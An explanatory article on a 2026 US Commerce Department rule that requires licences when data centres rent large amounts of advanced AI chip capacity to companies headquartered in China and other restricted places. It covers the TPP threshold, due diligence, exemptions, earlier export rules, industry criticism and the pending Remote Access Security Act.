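US controls on advanced AI chips date from October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them. They require a licence to send certain chips to certain places. When a company rents a chip over the internet, it sends in data and gets back results, while the chip stays in the data centre.

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts both decisions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreigners using software on American servers, as long as they could not download it or otherwise receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

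In November 2023, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries, even those outside China. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed the requirement on 31 May 2026 because some companies were unsure whether it still applied. The requirement left renting as the main legal way for Chinese companies to use these chips, as these three invented cases illustrate.

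| Arrangement | Licence generally needed before 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|
| A Beijing company imports 2,000 H100s into China | Yes |
| Its subsidiary buys 2,000 H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes |
| A Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s and rents them all to the Beijing company | No |

The third arrangement became a large business. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of NVIDIA computing power for China's leading AI companies.

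### How TPP reduces the precision problem

Export officials already used total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, excluding any gain from sparsity, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. If a chip has several TPP values, the highest one applies.

Halving the bit length of the numbers often doubles a chip's speed, so TPP, the product of the two, stays the same. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 at both 16 bits (989.5 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). Reaching 10^20 OP/s took twice as many H100s at 16 bits as at 8, but choosing between those precisions doesn't affect a threshold measured in TPP.

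The correction is less exact for NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip, whose 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed.

| Type of number | TPP of one H100 | TPP of one Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point | 15,832 | 64,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point | 15,832 | 140,000 |
| 4-bit floating-point | none listed | 140,000 |
| 8-bit integer | 15,832 | 2,000 |

A Rubin has a TPP of 140,000 because the highest figure among its number formats counts. Its owner can't lower that total by citing the chip's slow integer operations, as the executive order's wording might have allowed. Designers can still raise a chip's TPP by speeding up one format more than the others, but adding a shorter format no longer raises it automatically.

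At these values, 758 H100s or 86 Rubins are enough to pass 12,000,000 TPP. Two of NVIDIA's 72-chip Rubin racks would exceed the threshold, but one would not. For 8-bit operations, the threshold equals 1.5 × 10^18 OP/s, about 1/67 of the executive order's 10^20. For 16-bit operations, it equals 7.5 × 10^17 OP/s, about 1/133 of the order's figure.

### How section 744.24 works

The new section 744.24 of BIS's regulations still controls the chips themselves rather than declaring that renting them is an export, but it makes the need for a licence depend on who will use them remotely. Wiley's alert describes this as narrowing the old exception for cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

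The licence requirement covers exporting a chip from the United States, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it within a foreign country. A change in what the chip is used for counts as a transfer within a country. A data centre may therefore need a licence for chips it bought years earlier, even if it had no part in the original export.

Suppose a data centre operator in Norway imports 4,000 H100s to serve European customers, and the seller has no reason to expect any other use. The operator later rents 700 of them to a company from Shanghai, giving it access to about 11.1 million TPP. This doesn't require a licence under section 744.24. Another 100 chips would raise the customer's total to about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence before providing them.

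An operator can't avoid the threshold by putting the extra chips in a second, linked building. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlike the executive order, the definition doesn't require the machines to be in one place. It also depends on what the network does, which makes it better suited to covering training across several sites than a minimum link speed would be.

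It is less clear how to count several customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s in the same data centre. None alone passes the threshold, but together they have almost 32 million TPP. In the rule's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to supplying both "an entity" and "companies". The word "aggregate" in the threshold supports adding the customers' capacity together, and a cautious operator would do so.

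Section 744.24 also does not allow the usual exemption for foreign products in which American parts make up only a small share of the value. A covered American chip still counts after a manufacturer in another country has built it into a server.

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so it could let a Chinese hospital group rent 1,000 chips and refuse a company with military customers.

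### What sellers and data centres must check

The requirement applies when a party has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. In US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the use will occur, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A chip seller whose customer has announced a large contract with a Chinese AI company cannot protect itself by not asking about it.

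The deciding factor is whether the company using the computing power, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, to which the United States restricts arms sales. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Lebanon and Nicaragua. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

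A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered, even if all its staff are in Singapore. A German company's office in Shanghai is not covered by this test, because its ultimate parent is German. The test depends on where the customer is headquartered, even if the data centre is in Norway or Malaysia, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as restricting sales to data centres in the embargoed countries.

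The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed places. In practice this is a know-your-customer duty, and it is broader than the licence test. If a Chinese investor owns 20% of a Singapore company with no parent, the company may not need a licence to rent chips, but the data centre still has to look into the investor.

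These checks are harder for a chip manufacturer than for a data centre. The data centre negotiates with the customer and can see how many chips the customer uses. The manufacturer may sell to a server company, which sells to an operator, which rents to a reseller. The rule also covers indirect access.

### Existing services and exemptions

Data centres that were already supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new American chips could cost an operator that needs them every year more than a fine would, but it would matter less to an operator that doesn't plan to expand.

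A separate provision gives eligible chips that were already in transit when the rule took effect until 21 December 2026 to arrive, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, reasoning that they don't pose the same threat to national security. This keeps large, ordinary businesses out of the licensing system, but the exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which operators don't otherwise need to know under a capacity threshold. The operator can count chips but may not be able to tell whether they are training a recommender or a language model, and a customer could switch between the two.

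The second main part of the rule has no capacity threshold. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian operator buying ten advanced chips for local customers therefore needs a licence, even though the chips' combined capacity is far below 12,000,000 TPP.

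### Why the threshold is so low

A customer at the threshold would need about 5.3 years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, and more than ten years at 16-bit precision. No sensible developer would train a leading model this slowly, so the threshold does more than stop individual training runs of that size.

The same 758 H100s could complete smaller training runs. At 8-bit precision, they could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for models with serious risks, in a little over six months. Training a model the size of GPT-4, which takes roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, would take about 13 months.

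BIS also wants to stop the listed companies from running advanced models, citing uses such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Running a model for users takes far fewer chips at any one time than training it. A threshold at 10^20 OP/s would have allowed a Chinese company to rent 50,000 H100s in one data centre to serve a model trained elsewhere.

The low threshold also makes it harder to split a large cluster. To rent 100,000 H100s without a licence, a company would need at least 133 unconnected data centres, each with no more than 757 of its chips. Chips spread out this way would be of little use for training one model. Under the executive order, two unconnected halls of 50,000 chips each would have avoided the duty, even at 8-bit precision.

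Splitting works better for running models than for training them, because each request goes to one copy of the model and the copies don't need to exchange results. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 independent operators and direct each user to a site with free capacity. It is unclear whether BIS would call those sites "linked" when only the customer's own software connects them. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's prediction that Chinese companies may move training to China and run models overseas, which is consistent with this weakness in the rule.

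The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai could rent roughly 8,000 and 12,000 chips all year with their research budgets. Both were far below the 10^20 OP/s threshold. But if they used that many H100s at a single foreign data centre, they would have 11 and 16 times the capacity that now needs a licence.

Most companies that use AI would never approach the threshold, because renting 757 H100s for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour costs more than $16 million. But at a data centre with 280,000 H100 equivalents, the size of the one at Nusajaya in Malaysia in April 2026, companies from the listed places could use less than 0.3% of the capacity without a licence.

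### Earlier export rules

BIS had been moving towards capacity limits and customer checks for two years. In 2024, it extended its validated end-user programme, which approves trusted foreign buyers in advance, to data centres. STR Trade's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that approved centres had to meet strict physical and cyber security standards. American exporters could then send them chips without applying for a licence for each shipment.

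BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, used capacity much more directly. Issued in the Biden administration's last week in office, it set limits in TPP for whole countries and for individual buyers. Most countries would have received 790,000,000 TPP over a set period, which Perkins Coie put at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. They could have doubled this through an agreement with the United States.

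Smaller buyers had a separate allowance, which Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* gives as 26,900,000 TPP of chips per buyer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the buyer had to provide a certificate and tell BIS when it reached the limit. Any shipment of at least 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s, required advance notice.

This allowance was more than twice the 2026 threshold, but it applied to chips delivered during a year, whoever used them. It reset each January, so a buyer could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s in three years. The 2026 threshold applies to the capacity that certain customers can use at one time, so it never resets.

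BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but some of the rule's conditions stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that publishes trade regulations, still listed a condition that barred certain approved companies from placing more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a list of countries. The share was measured in total processing performance (TPP) and included chips belonging to parent companies and subsidiaries.

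A third rule, published in January 2026, covered remote customers directly. It set conditions for licences to export certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The company receiving the chips had to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Applicants also had to list remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there (Federal Register, advance copy). The conditions applied customer screening to a particular shipment of chips and set no minimum cluster size.

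### Comparison with the 2023 threshold

The executive order's cluster threshold and section 744.24 both measure theoretical capacity, but they serve different purposes.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell the government where the largest clusters are | Keep companies from listed places from renting large amounts of advanced computing power |
| What counts | The whole cluster | Capacity supplied to those companies |
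| Threshold in H100s | 50,500 at 8-bit precision or 101,000 at 16-bit | 758 at either |
| Who has the duty | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, including foreign data centres |
| Several sites | Counted separately | Counted together if linked |
| Main duty | Report | Get a licence and check customers |
| Clusters in the United States | Covered | Apparently not covered |

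A data centre with 1,000 H100s needs a licence under section 744.24 if it rents them all to a Chinese company, but one with a million H100s needs none if it has no customers from the listed places. The threshold therefore does not give officials a general register of large clusters, although they will learn about some from licence applications.

The last row of the table leaves a gap for data centres inside the United States. BIS describes the data centres as "wherever located", but a licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A sale of chips by NVIDIA to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Norway without a licence may still be able to rent them in Virginia, if no other restriction applies.

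This has some logic, because American officials can order a company in Virginia to cut off a customer or produce its records far more easily than they can a company in Norway. But they would first have to know about the customer, and the 2024 cloud proposal that would have required American providers to identify foreign customers never took effect.

### Criticism of the rule

Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity across sites as key issues for industry to raise with BIS. It suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from what they supply to others. This might keep unrelated machines out of the calculation, but it would make the data centres less flexible, since operators normally move customers to whichever machines are free.

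Morrison Foerster also disputes BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely, calling them "significant but contestable". Operators have a good answer if BIS accuses them of having broken the law merely by renting out computing power, because the bureau had said twice that this was outside its regulations.

Parekh makes the related political argument that most of the Malaysian business came from a system the US government had chosen for good reasons. That makes the sudden change harder on companies that followed the old rules, but it doesn't show that officials should have kept those rules.

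The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. It issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comments, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule written by others. BIS staff will still have to decide what counts as a linked data centre and which customers to add together.

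The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, so BIS has yet to answer most of these objections formally. In general, it defends the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips. If a Chinese company needs a licence to own 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let the company use the same machines remotely without one. This is a strong argument for controlling rentals in some way, but it doesn't settle where the threshold should be.

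Analysts at SemiAnalysis have focused on the economic effects. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, supported some restrictions a week before the rule took effect but warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests. By early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI, the firm had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Banks had put related loans on hold, and NVIDIA had reportedly told partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

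These losses can't all be attributed to the capacity threshold. The four countries are probably the Southeast Asian ones that now need licences for advanced chips in any quantity. The rule was also meant to prevent some of the lost business. It would be more useful to know how much business the data centres lost with other customers, but nobody appears to have published that figure.

The threshold also does nothing about chips already smuggled into China, because a company that physically has the chips doesn't need to rent them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up there. At the first Colossus site's ratio of chips to power, that would be about a million H100s. The country licences may make smuggling harder in future.

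### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote use of a chip without having to find that the chip itself was exported or transferred. This would give rental controls a firmer legal basis and could let the bureau cover Chinese customers of data centres in the United States.

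The House of Representatives had passed the bill by 12 November 2026, according to Patel and colleagues, who expected it or something similar to move forward. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among forthcoming legislation. It does not appear to have passed the Senate, and like the other pending bills it will lapse if it hasn't become law by 3 January 2027. Section 744.24 will stay in force whether or not the bill becomes law, unless BIS changes it or a court strikes it down.
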